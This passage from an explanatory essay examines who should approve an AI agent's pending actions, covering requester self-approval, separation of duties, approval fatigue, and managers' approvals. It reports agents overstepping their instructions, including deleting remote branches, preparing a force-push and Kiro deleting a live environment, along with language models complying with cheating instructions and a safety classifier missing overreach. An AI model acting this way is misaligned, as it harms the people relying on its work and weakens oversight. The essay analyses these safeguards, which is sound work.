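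Some of the 96 approvals may have been reasonable. A real traveler may welcome a call to the airport, and because the travel plans are her own, she is entitled to add it to the task by approving it. If the merge agent offered to tidy up a colleague's records as well, the account manager might also be pleased, but the colleague would bear the consequences.

Yan also tested whether people do better by deciding in advance. Another 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day.

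This group approved 133 of the 199 overreach prompts it saw, or 67%. After statistical adjustment, its control designs blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than individual approval. The approval rate may be higher partly because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it. Yan compared whole designs and can't say which feature caused the difference. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that requesters will protect themselves by writing their own rules.

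### What a 97% acceptance rate shows

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post on how it built auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. The figures may come from different samples, so they don't establish a trend. In the announcement, Anthropic presents the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

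That acknowledgement matters, because the acceptance rate depends on what the agent proposes as well as on how carefully people read. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that propose a harmful action, $c$ the share of harmful actions that users reject, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that they reject by mistake. The acceptance rate is then

$$A = (1-p)(1-f) + p(1-c)$$

Suppose 3% of prompts are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects only those and accepts 97%. Someone who rejects 3% of prompts at random, without reading them, also accepts 97%.

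Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they can be critical. But a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. The rejection rate for plans includes every kind of disagreement, so it doesn't show how many dangerous commands people miss.

Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

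The result also illustrates why an acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well users catch dangerous commands. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous and users never rejected a safe one, a user who caught every dangerous command would accept 99% of prompts, while one who caught 13.6% of them would accept about 99.9%.

Anthropic was testing its own product against the manual review it wanted to replace. The testers worked in an artificial environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less context and none of their own work was at risk. Developers might read more carefully when the files are their own. The experiment is still much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, because the experimenters knew the right answer to the planted prompt in advance.

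The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the usual account of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agent users have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. When users rarely have to help the system, they lose track of what it is doing and are less prepared to step in.

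A run of good results may have a similar effect. One of the twelve people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

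Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so repetition doesn't explain everything. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who decided every action, but they approved a larger share of the overreach. Reducing the number of prompts could help, but requesters may still judge the remaining ones poorly.

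### Knowing the intent and knowing the consequences

In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a shared body of code). The agent found matching branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them. The user could have said immediately whether they meant only the copies on their own machine, but they might not have known the consequences of deleting the remote branches, such as whether a colleague still needed one.

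Anthropic's classifier has trouble with the same distinction. In an early test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related instruction as consent. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent prepared a *force-push*, which can overwrite the code's shared history. A human requester can have the opposite problem, because she knows what she meant to allow but doesn't realize what a force-push can destroy.

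The experiments probably understate the value of knowing the intent behind a request, because most of them told participants what the intent was. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants worked from written requirements. In the second and third studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants only imagined that they had made the requests. Someone checking her own request would know things that no brief contains and might care more about the answer.

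None of these researchers compared requesters with other human approvers. Anthropic compared people with a classifier, and Yan compared three designs in which the user made all the human decisions. Most of the tasks were programming exercises or personal errands, and none required changes to a shared company database. The low detection rates are a reason to doubt that requesters judge consequences well, but they don't show that anyone else would do better.

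One exercise in Ma and colleagues' study suggests that reviewers may miss flaws even in work they didn't produce. The 20 professionals reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Seventy percent noticed that it left out everyone who hadn't adopted the software under study, a problem visible in the text. Nobody noticed that the conclusions failed to report a null result, which they could catch only by comparing the conclusions with the figures, where the correlations were close to zero.

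The merge would require the same kind of comparison. If the prompt showed twenty sample pairs from the account manager's own 300 records, she could check them against customers she knows. For pairs from the other teams' 900, she would have only the names and switchboard numbers, which may be the same details the agent used to call them duplicates.

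## When the requester's own approval is not enough

The account manager is both requester and approver if she answers the approval prompt for her own merge, an arrangement called *self-approval*. She can compare what the agent is about to do with what she wanted. If the agent has listed every customer in the same office building as a duplicate, she can reject the list, though requesters often miss such errors.

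Comparing the agent's list of proposed merges with what the requester wanted doesn't help if she wanted the wrong thing. She may believe that two entries with the same switchboard number always belong to the same customer. The list will then match her belief, and she will approve it however long she studies it. She may also be rushing to finish before a mailing goes out, so the deadline that made her ask for the merge also gives her a reason to approve it.

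The requester may be dishonest. Suppose the company pays commission to whoever holds a customer's record. She could ask the agent to merge a colleague's customer record into one of her own and collect the commission. The approval prompt would describe exactly what she intended, so she would approve it.

The traditional remedy is *separation of duties*, a rule that no one person may both initiate and authorize a sensitive action. A second person might know something the requester doesn't, such as that two branches can share a switchboard. A dishonest account manager would have to deceive that person or persuade them to join in.

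### Why organizations separate proposals from approvals

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain how organizations survive when the people making the decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences. They divide a decision into four steps:

- *Initiation*: someone proposes a use of the organization's resources.
- *Ratification*: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
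- *Implementation*: someone carries them out.
- *Monitoring*: someone measures how well the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen call initiating and implementing a decision *decision management*, and ratifying and monitoring it *decision control*. People who manage decisions without bearing the gains and losses are more likely to act against the interests of those who bear them. Fama and Jensen hypothesize that organizations with such managers survive partly because they give management and control of the same decision to different people.

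The account manager initiates the merge, and the agent implements it on her instruction. If she also ratifies the merge by approving it, only monitoring is left for someone else, and that comes too late for a merge that can't be undone.

Fama and Jensen mention a similar rule from auditing, under which an employee who handles billing should not also receive or record customers' payments. Someone with both jobs could steal a payment and alter the records to hide the theft.

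Besides formal approval, they describe *mutual monitoring*, in which people who work together learn things about one another that their superiors can't easily see. An agent can remove some of this monitoring. If the account manager had to ask a database administrator to merge the records, the administrator would see the request and might ask why a colleague's customer was on the list. If she asks an agent instead, the administrator may never hear of it.

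Fama and Jensen support their hypothesis by describing how corporations, partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits organize decisions. They don't measure how many bad decisions a second person prevents. A later critique, *Owners vs executives and decisions vs control*, objects that "decision management" and "decision control" are undefined terms that don't describe what happens in organizations. According to the critique, nobody can control a decision, only the implementation and outcomes of a plan. This is a serious objection to their account of company boards, but it matters less for a pending action, because the approver decides whether the action is carried out.

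### Dishonest requests and compliant agents

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so someone who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 gained four cents.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. In the second study, 801 people took part, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did. The rates of honesty were similar in both studies:

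| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort with cheating. Writing "if the roll is 2, report 6" means spelling out a lie, which people can avoid by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the details to the machine. The 15% figure rests on a strict definition that counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating.

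People usually instruct workplace agents in ordinary language. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues tested this by having 390 participants write instructions for both human and machine agents. The participants themselves classified 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent raters classified 40% that way. Neither measure gave evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. This study therefore gives a company no reason to expect more dishonest requests just because the assistant is a machine.

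Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to act as agents and follow instructions. About half refused when the instructions called for full cheating, while the language models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) overwhelmingly complied. Adding explicit prohibitions for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. These models are all old now, and newer ones may refuse more often.

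A person who can refuse a dishonest request is an informal check on the requester. A company that gives that person's work to an agent may lose the check, and the requester's own approval doesn't replace it.

A specific approval prompt might still discourage some people from cheating. "Move Daniel's customer into your account" is harder to approve innocently than "tidy up the list", and participants in the experiment were far more honest when they had to spell out each report. But about a quarter of them still cheated. The experiment had no approval step and involved only a few cents, so it can't show how often employees would approve their own dishonest requests.

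### Two participants, one human judgment

Software can require two participants for an action without requiring two people. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to count the participants. It defines a *principal* as anyone or anything that holds authority in a system, such as a user, an agent or a reviewing model. A group of principals is *sufficient* for an outcome if the system's rules let the group produce it without anyone else. A *minimal sufficient coalition* is a sufficient group that would no longer be sufficient if it lost any member.

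Let $\mathcal{H}(x)$ be the set of minimal sufficient coalitions for an outcome $x$. The smallest number of participants able to produce it is

$$m(x) = \min_{S \in \mathcal{H}(x)} |S|$$

Chen and colleagues applied this measure to 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. In the "Ask for approval" mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 597 were possible. The agent could produce 318 of these alone, and the other 279 required both the agent and the user. In "Full Access" mode, the agent could produce all 599 alone.

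Codex also has an "Approve for me" mode, in which a language model reviews requests instead of the user. The same 279 outcomes need two participants whether the user or the model decides.

In "Ask for approval" mode, the user who approves an action is often the one who requested it. The action needs both her and the agent, but only one human has judged whether it should happen. Her approval usefully limits what the agent can do on its own, but it doesn't limit what she can use the agent to do.

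Separation of duties needs a different test. Let $P$ be the set of people and $u$ the requester. An action $x$ passes if every coalition that can produce it includes a person other than the requester:

$$(S \cap P) \setminus \{u\} \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal{H}(x)$$

The merge fails this test if the account manager and the agent can carry it out on their own, and passes if the head of the data team must also agree. Adding a second language model to review the merge would make three participants, but the merge would still fail.

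The word "every" matters because a company might add the data team to the list of eligible approvers and leave the account manager on it. If one approval is enough, she can still release the merge alone. Chen and colleagues call this *authority replication*, where a new participant can exercise existing authority independently. They contrast it with *authority separation*, where the new participant's contribution is necessary. A company that wants a second judgment therefore has to name another approver and remove the requester's power to give the deciding approval.

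### Self-approval rules in existing products

GitHub has such a rule for Copilot, its coding agent. Copilot submits a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that others can review before it joins the main code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository (a project's store of code) requires approvals, the developer who gave Copilot the task can't provide one, so a colleague must approve the change before it can go in.

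When a developer asks Copilot for a change, Copilot opens the pull request. A check that only compared the author's account with the approver's would accept the developer's approval, because the two accounts differ. GitHub instead treats her as approving her own work. She can still read the change, ask Copilot to correct it or refuse to go ahead.

The rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals. In September 2026, GitHub also began letting administrators count Copilot's own code review as a required approval, an option that is off by default.

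Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes two roles for users of Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs cloud services. "Standard Users" can chat with the agent and request actions but not approve them, while "Administrators" can approve them. In Microsoft's example, an engineer asks the agent to fix a configuration problem and a manager approves the fix. The server enforces the roles, so a Standard User will get an error even if the web portal lets them click "approve".

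Separate roles for requesting and approving don't guarantee that two people are involved, because an Administrator also has full access to the chat and can request an action there. Microsoft lists nothing that an Administrator cannot do and mentions no ban on approving one's own request. The person who creates an agent automatically becomes an Administrator, so the same person might build the agent, request an action and approve it. Microsoft may enforce a ban that it hasn't documented. A company could check by having an Administrator request a harmless change in a test system and then try to approve it.

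Microsoft documents a ban on self-approval in Entra, its service for managing identities and access. Entra's Privileged Identity Management lets people activate powerful roles when they need them, and a company can require someone to approve each activation. Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* states that approvers can't approve their own requests. An answer on the support forum Microsoft Q&A (2025) adds that an approver who requests activation must ask another authorized person to approve it.

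Entra also doesn't let *service principals*, the identities that programs use, approve requests, so an administrator couldn't have an agent sign in as one and give the second approval.

The Entra rule concerns access to a role, whereas a pending action is one use of that access. A colleague who lets the head of the data team activate an administrator role for an afternoon hasn't approved the merges she makes that afternoon. A company that wants a second judgment on a merge also needs a rule for that step.

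Other products have let the configuration determine whether people can approve their own requests. In *Access Requests* (2024), a question on the support site of the identity company Okta, a customer complained that when a group's owners were the approvers, an owner could approve their own request for access to the group. The customer's auditors had flagged this. Okta may have changed the product since then, but the same conflict can arise with agents. If the merge agent sends every request to the "record owner", the account manager will receive the requests for her own 300 records.

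### Amazon's Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes in mid-December. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that Amazon normally requires.

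Amazon disputed the report. It said the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one region. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

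Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree about whether to blame the agent, but their accounts are compatible on who could approve the change. A default prompt would presumably have gone to the engineer using Kiro, whose permissions were broad enough to let the change through. It is unclear from these accounts whether Kiro showed a prompt in December or what the engineer would have seen in it.

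Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A peer who approves an engineer's access but doesn't review each change may never see what the engineer's agent later proposes to delete.

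The case is weak evidence of what a second approver would have done. The account of the missing approval comes from anonymous employees, and Amazon had a commercial reason to defend its agent. A second engineer might have rejected the deletion, or might have trusted the first engineer and approved it.

Amazon's retail website had separate outages in March 2026. Fortune (2026) described a report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, reported instead that temporary safety practices added "controlled friction" to changes on about 335 important systems. The peer-review rule for AWS is therefore the only new approval rule that Amazon has confirmed.

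One of the March incidents is a plausible example of a mistaken requester. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer who believed the advice would presumably have approved an action based on it, but a colleague who knew the wiki was out of date might have stopped it.

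### Handoffs and scheduled runs

To enforce a ban on self-approval, a company must know who the requester is, which is difficult when several people instruct the same agent. Suppose the account manager asks for the merge and goes on holiday. A colleague takes over the conversation and tells the agent to include customers with similar names. If the software records only the person who started the conversation, the colleague can approve a list he helped create.

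The same situation can arise with Copilot, because GitHub lets anyone with write access to a repository ask Copilot for further changes by commenting on its pull request. In an earlier version of its instructions, GitHub applied the approval rule to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. Read literally, that wording would let a colleague who later directed half of the changes approve the result. The current version refers only to "your approval" and doesn't explain how the rule applies to someone who joins later.

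The safest rule would treat everyone whose instructions shaped the pending action as a requester. In the merge, this would prevent both the account manager and her colleague from approving. But it could also exclude too many people, such as a reviewer from the data team who only makes the action smaller by asking the agent to remove ten doubtful pairs from the list. A company could let her still approve a request after narrowing it, and require a new approver if she adds to it. This works for a list of records, but not for changes to code, where removing one line can do as much damage as adding one.

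On a scheduled run, the requester is still the person who created the schedule. Anyone who has since changed what the agent does should count as a requester too, so the software has to store all their names with the schedule.

In Azure SRE Agent, Standard Users and Administrators can create scheduled tasks. An Administrator could set up a weekly task in March and approve its proposed actions in June. The delay might give her a fresh look at the work, but she would still be approving her own request.

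Each scheduled task also has a *run mode*, which determines whether the agent asks before acting. Microsoft's table of roles doesn't specify whether a Standard User who creates a task may choose the mode in which the agent acts without asking. If they can, someone who isn't allowed to approve an action could avoid the need for approval by choosing that mode.

Some work starts with an event, such as an alarm from a failing server. Microsoft has an "Author" role for people who write *response plans*, the agent's instructions for such events. Authors can't approve actions or chat with the agent. The person who wrote a plan therefore can't also approve the agent's response, unless the company has made that person an Administrator too.

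### Colleagues who approve each other's requests

Two account managers could satisfy separation of duties by approving each other's merges, because the requester and approver would always be different people. But each would soon need the other's approval, so a manager who asks awkward questions may find her own request delayed.

Fama and Jensen discuss a similar risk on company boards, where outside directors could collude with the managers they are supposed to control. They expect reputation to prevent this, because most outside directors hold important positions in other organizations, and their value there falls if a board they sit on fails badly. Partners in professional firms share liability for one another's work, so they have a financial reason to check it.

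The account managers may have neither incentive. If a merge goes wrong, the blame will probably fall on the person who asked for it. A company could make approvers answer for what they approve, or choose an approver whose own requests go to someone other than the requester. The second option is hard in a small team. If only two people understand the records, an outsider would be more independent but might not know whether two records belong to the same customer.

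A reviewer can't tell from a log of who approves whose requests whether two people are colluding. In a team of two, the members will approve each other's requests whether or not they are colluding. If an approver has never refused a request, they may have been careless, or the requests may all have been sound. A reviewer would learn more by rechecking a sample of approved merges.

Requiring a colleague's approval makes fraud harder than self-approval does, even if the colleague is friendly. To steal a customer, the account manager would have to involve the colleague, who could later report her, or hope that the colleague didn't read the list.

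### When self-approval is adequate

Separating the requester from the approver takes time, and Fama and Jensen don't recommend it everywhere. They argue that in a small organization, one person or a few people with the relevant knowledge can efficiently both manage and control decisions. The risk of abuse is limited if those people also bear most of the gains and losses. A shop owner who approves her own agent's stock orders fits this description, because she knows what sells and bears the loss on unsold stock.

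An employee rarely bears the losses so directly. The account manager comes close when her agent rearranges her own calendar or drafts notes that only she will read. Her 300 customer records are a harder case. She knows those customers best and has permission to change their records, but the company loses the order histories if she is wrong. She passes the authority test, but the company must still decide whether the risk justifies a second opinion.

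The decision can be put as a rough calculation. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful even though the requester approved it, $d$ the chance that a second approver would stop it, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, and $c$ the cost of the second approval, including the delay. Ignoring sound requests that the second approver wrongly rejects, the second approval is worth its cost if

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

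Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in fifty approved merges is harmful, a second reviewer would stop a quarter of those, and each review costs $10. The second approval pays for itself if a harmful merge costs more than $2,000. A harmful merge that someone can reverse in a minute will usually cost much less.

The calculation leaves out deterrence. A requester who knows that someone else will review the request may not attempt the fraud, so $p$ may fall. The calculation also treats all losses alike, whoever suffers them. If the account manager's request would damage another team's 900 records, a low expected loss wouldn't give her the right to approve it.

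Waiting for a second person's approval can also be worse than the risk of going without it. Suppose a server fails at 3 a.m. and only one administrator is awake. The company could let her approve her own agent's repair if the software records it and a colleague reviews it in the morning. In Fama and Jensen's terms, she takes over ratification while someone else keeps monitoring. This arrangement would suit restarting the server but not deleting the only copy of its data, which her colleague could not undo in the morning.

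## Approval by the requester's manager

If the account manager isn't allowed to approve her own merge, her manager is an easy person to ask instead. The company already knows who he is, and he probably already approves her holidays and expenses.

### How the software finds the manager

Most companies keep a staff directory that lists each employee's manager. When an agent stops for approval, the workflow software can look up the requester's manager and send that person the approval request. If the manager is away, the request can go to a substitute they chose in advance or to their own manager.

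Spending limits can also change the approver. If a team leader may approve up to €1,000 and the request is for €4,000, the software checks the team leader's manager and continues up the hierarchy until it finds someone with a high enough limit.

The search for a manager has to start from the person who made the request, because a search from an agent-owned account may find no manager. The manager's deputy can also be the wrong approver. For example, a manager going on holiday might name the account manager who made the request as his deputy, and she would then be asked to approve her own request.

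The directory may be out of date as well. In *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed 13 people who manage access to buildings or files at five organizations. Six described times when nobody had told them about staff changes that affected who should have access. If changes to the directory are missed in the same way, requests from an employee who changed teams in May could still go to her old manager in June.

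### An expense claim

Microsoft's *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)* is a 45-minute exercise in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents. An employee gives the agent the date, amount, category and reason for an expense and uploads a receipt. The claim then goes through these steps:

1. An AI model compares the claim with the company's expense policy. It rejects the claim if the date or category falls outside the policy, the receipt is missing or unclear, or the amount breaks a limit.
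2. If the claim passes and is for €300 or less, the software approves it without asking anyone.
3. If the claim passes and is for more than €300, the manager receives a message with the employee's name, the amount and the reason, and approves or rejects it.
4. The agent emails the result to the employee.

The sample claim is for €343 of meals, with "Team bonding" as the reason, and a manager is a good approver for it. The manager probably knows whether the team went out and whether the evening was worth the money, and has the authority to spend it if the cost comes out of their budget.

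The manager has to trust the AI model on the rest, because the message he receives doesn't include the receipt. The model is instructed to reject claims that exceed a monthly limit, but it receives only the current claim, so it can't add up earlier ones. An employee with two receipts for €300 each could submit them separately, and neither claim would reach the manager.

The exercise also leaves out the directory lookup. The learner enters the approver's email address, and Microsoft tells learners to use their own, so the same person submits the claim and approves it. This is fine for a test, but a builder who put the flow into service unchanged would receive every claim over €300 for approval, including any of their own.

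### What a manager can permit

Managers can decide matters the company has put them in charge of. These usually include which work their team does first, how it spends its budget and how its members use the company's authority. If the account manager's agent has drafted an email offering a customer 10% off, her manager can judge whether she should make that offer in the company's name.

For the customer merge, the requester's manager can decide whether tidying the list is worth doing before the mailing. He can probably also permit changes to his own team's records, including the requester's 300. The other 900 belong to teams that don't report to him, so being her manager doesn't let him authorize changes to them. A special role could give him wider powers, as the Administrator role does in Azure SRE Agent.

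NHI Mgmt Group's *Who should approve sensitive access requests in an enterprise workflow?* similarly recommends that managers judge whether there is a business need and that resource owners judge the risk to their data or system. This is industry advice about access requests, and the group does not test whether dividing the work this way leads to better decisions.

The manager may also have a stake in the merge. If it moves another team's customer into his team's list, it raises both his sales figures and the account manager's commission. The requester and approver are different people, as separation of duties requires, but both benefit from taking the other team's customer.

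The company could send the request to a head of sales who oversees all the teams. She may have authority over all 1,200 records, but she probably knows even less than the manager about whether two of them describe the same customer.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a superior with the right to refuse may still approve almost everything. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a proposal often keeps formal authority but loses real authority to the subordinate who made it.

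In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look identical at first, or do nothing. Each can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes the one he likes best, and she accepts it. The superior's expected payoff is

$$U = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

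Here $E$ is the chance that the superior becomes informed, $e$ is the chance that the subordinate does, and $B$ is the superior's profit from her favorite project. The subordinate's favorite project gives the superior a fraction $\alpha$ of that profit on average, so $\alpha$ measures how closely their interests agree. The last term, $g(E)$, is the superior's cost of investigating.

The superior expects to gain something from the proposal because $\alpha$ is above zero, whereas a project she picked blindly could be a disaster. Given how little she knows, it makes sense that she rubber-stamps the proposal.

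She could avoid this by investigating more, but that has a cost. She does best to continue until a little more checking costs as much as it gains:

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g'(E)$$

If the subordinate is usually well informed and usually wants the same thing as the superior, $\alpha e$ is close to 1 and the left side is close to zero, so the superior has little reason to check. An AI agent that usually prepares sound proposals could likewise lead a manager to check less and so miss more of the unsound ones.

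Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each proposal. She also reviews urgent proposals less carefully, because delay reduces the value of the project. They suggest that a subordinate whose project doesn't suit the superior might delay proposing it to leave her less time to investigate, though this might make her suspicious. The account manager could do this by asking for the merge an hour before the mailing.

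Subordinates may also keep information to themselves. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the superior's is better off not helping her investigate, because she might then overrule him. Agent software can reduce this problem by taking the list of affected records directly from the pending action, so the manager doesn't have to rely on the account manager's description.

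The basic model predicts that an uninformed superior will accept whatever the subordinate proposes because it assumes that even a project that suits only the subordinate does the superior no harm. That assumption doesn't fit the merge. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would harm her, she can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that rules those out. Even without knowing the customers, the manager could likewise refuse the merge until the request lists who holds each record and shows matching tax numbers for each pair.

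Aghion and Tirole illustrate the model with companies such as General Motors but don't test it on data. The model explains why a manager might approve without looking, but not how often managers do so.

### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose a manager receives 1,000 requests, of which 5% are bad. He examines 20% of the requests, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. When he examines a bad request, he catches it 80% of the time. The share of all requests that are both bad and approved is

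$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.20 \times 0.80) = 0.042$$

There are 50 bad requests, and he examines ten of them. He stops eight and approves the other 42, so 4.2% of all requests are still bad and approved. The table shows what happens if he works differently:

| How the manager works | Bad requests stopped | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Examines 20% at random and catches 80% | 8 | 42 |
| Examines 20% at random and catches all | 10 | 40 |
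| Examines 50% at random and catches 80% | 20 | 30 |
| Examines the riskiest-looking 20%, which include half the bad requests, and catches 80% | 20 | 30 |

Better judgment barely helps a manager who leaves most requests unread. Here, choosing which requests to read helps as much as reading two and a half times as many, but only if the bad requests look risky.

If agents double the number of requests and the manager has no extra time to review them, he can examine only 10% of them. He still stops eight bad requests, but he now approves 92 bad ones.

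### Evidence from access reviews

The closest evidence comes from *access reviews*, in which managers and others periodically check employees' permissions and revoke those no longer needed. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) used interviews to find out why these reviews are difficult. The problems included the number of permissions, their technical complexity and the frequency of the reviews.

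They concluded that a reviewer needs information about the employees, their jobs, their access rights and how the access policy has changed over time. They then designed an interface called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved their accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. Jaferian's thesis on the same work, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, reports the same improvements but gives the number of participants as 430.

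Bauer and colleagues found a gap between the people who know what access someone should have and the people who can see or change the access they do have. One administrator sent monthly access lists to the people responsible for each area so they could check them. Two interviewees who regularly received such lists checked them only once or twice a year, although they wanted to do it more often. When they did, they occasionally found people who shouldn't have had access.

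Most of these interviews were about doors and swipe cards, and the interviewees were administrators, not line managers reviewing their own staff. For the master's thesis *User Resistance to the Access Review Component of SailPoint IdentityIQ by Managers*, Mudzunga (2022) interviewed 11 line managers at a South African bank. The bank required a review at least once a year, but some managers didn't do theirs. Their reasons included fear of making a mistake, software that seemed hard to use, and a belief that the review had little value and that skipping it had no consequences.

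Mudzunga asked managers what they thought "bank managers are resisting", which presumes resistance. The thesis therefore offers plausible reasons for skipped reviews but can't show how common those reasons are.

A newer study suggests that reviewers miss many excessive permissions. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organizations is excessive. The average estimate was 22.8%, which they contrast with an earlier case study in which reviewers revoked only 1.2%. The estimate doesn't come from the organization in the case study, so the difference isn't a measured miss rate. Still, 1.2% would be an unusually low share of excessive permissions.

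The researchers also ran an experiment with 102 students, who each reviewed 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive. A one-page document described what each team did, and a careful reader could work out every correct answer from it.

The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. Of the permissions they kept, 21.6% were excessive, down from 50% at the start. Based on the reported averages, they seem to have revoked about three-quarters of the excessive permissions and about an eighth of the legitimate ones.

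The students did far better than the 1.2% figure would suggest, and the document may be one reason. But every student had it, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The students also had a much easier search than most managers do, because half of the permissions were excessive.

The experiment tested whether preselected answers help. Students who started with "accept" selected took 19 minutes, compared with 26 for those who started with no answer selected, and were about as accurate. Students who started with "reject" selected revoked more permissions, but the extra revocations included legitimate permissions, and these students were no better at removing excessive ones. In each group with preselected answers, one student appears to have submitted all 160 answers unchanged.

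Two of the authors, Baumer and Kern, work for Nexis, the company whose review software the students used. They nonetheless report that improving decisions will require more than changing the default.

Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may not work either. A specialist told Baumer and colleagues that when his company required a written note for each permission, one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

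### From access reviews to agent actions

In an access review, a manager decides whether an employee still needs a permission, which she might use in many ways or not at all. A pending action is a specific event with a known requester and purpose, so the manager may find it easier to judge "send this customer a 10% discount" than a permission called "CRM_WRITE_2". He may also pay more attention to a single request than to the hundredth permission on a list.

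Agent actions are also harder to review than employee access. Someone is usually waiting for the answer, so the manager is under the time pressure that Aghion and Tirole describe. Access reviewers struggled with the names of permissions, and an agent's tool call can be just as obscure. Mistakes may also be harder to reverse. Nobody can restore the records after a bad merge, whereas an administrator can reinstate an employee's access if a manager wrongly revokes it.

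Access reviews and action approvals also differ in what happens when a manager ignores them. If he ignores an access review and the company does nothing, employees keep permissions they shouldn't have, whereas an agent can't proceed if he ignores its pending action. This is safer, but the account manager will complain about the delay, and the quickest way to satisfy her is to click "approve". A company therefore can't infer from a low revocation rate in access reviews what share of agent actions its managers would approve.

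The kinds of information that Jaferian and colleagues identified probably matter for agent actions too. To review the merge, the manager would need to know who requested it and why, whether her job includes maintaining these records, which teams hold them, and how large her previous merges were. Most of this is already in company systems. Their results suggest that a better display might save the manager time without making his decisions more accurate.

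### Deterrence and blame

Requiring the manager's approval can deter abuse even if he doesn't read requests carefully. If the account manager knows that her manager might look, she may not try to steal a colleague's customer. His approval also gives the company someone who must answer for the decision.

The assumed numbers above show how deterrence could work. A bad request has a 16% chance of failing, because the manager examines 20% of requests and catches 80% of the bad ones. Suppose the account manager would gain $G$ from the theft and lose $F$ if he caught her. If she cares only about the money, the theft is a bad bet when

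$$0.16\,F > 0.84\,G$$

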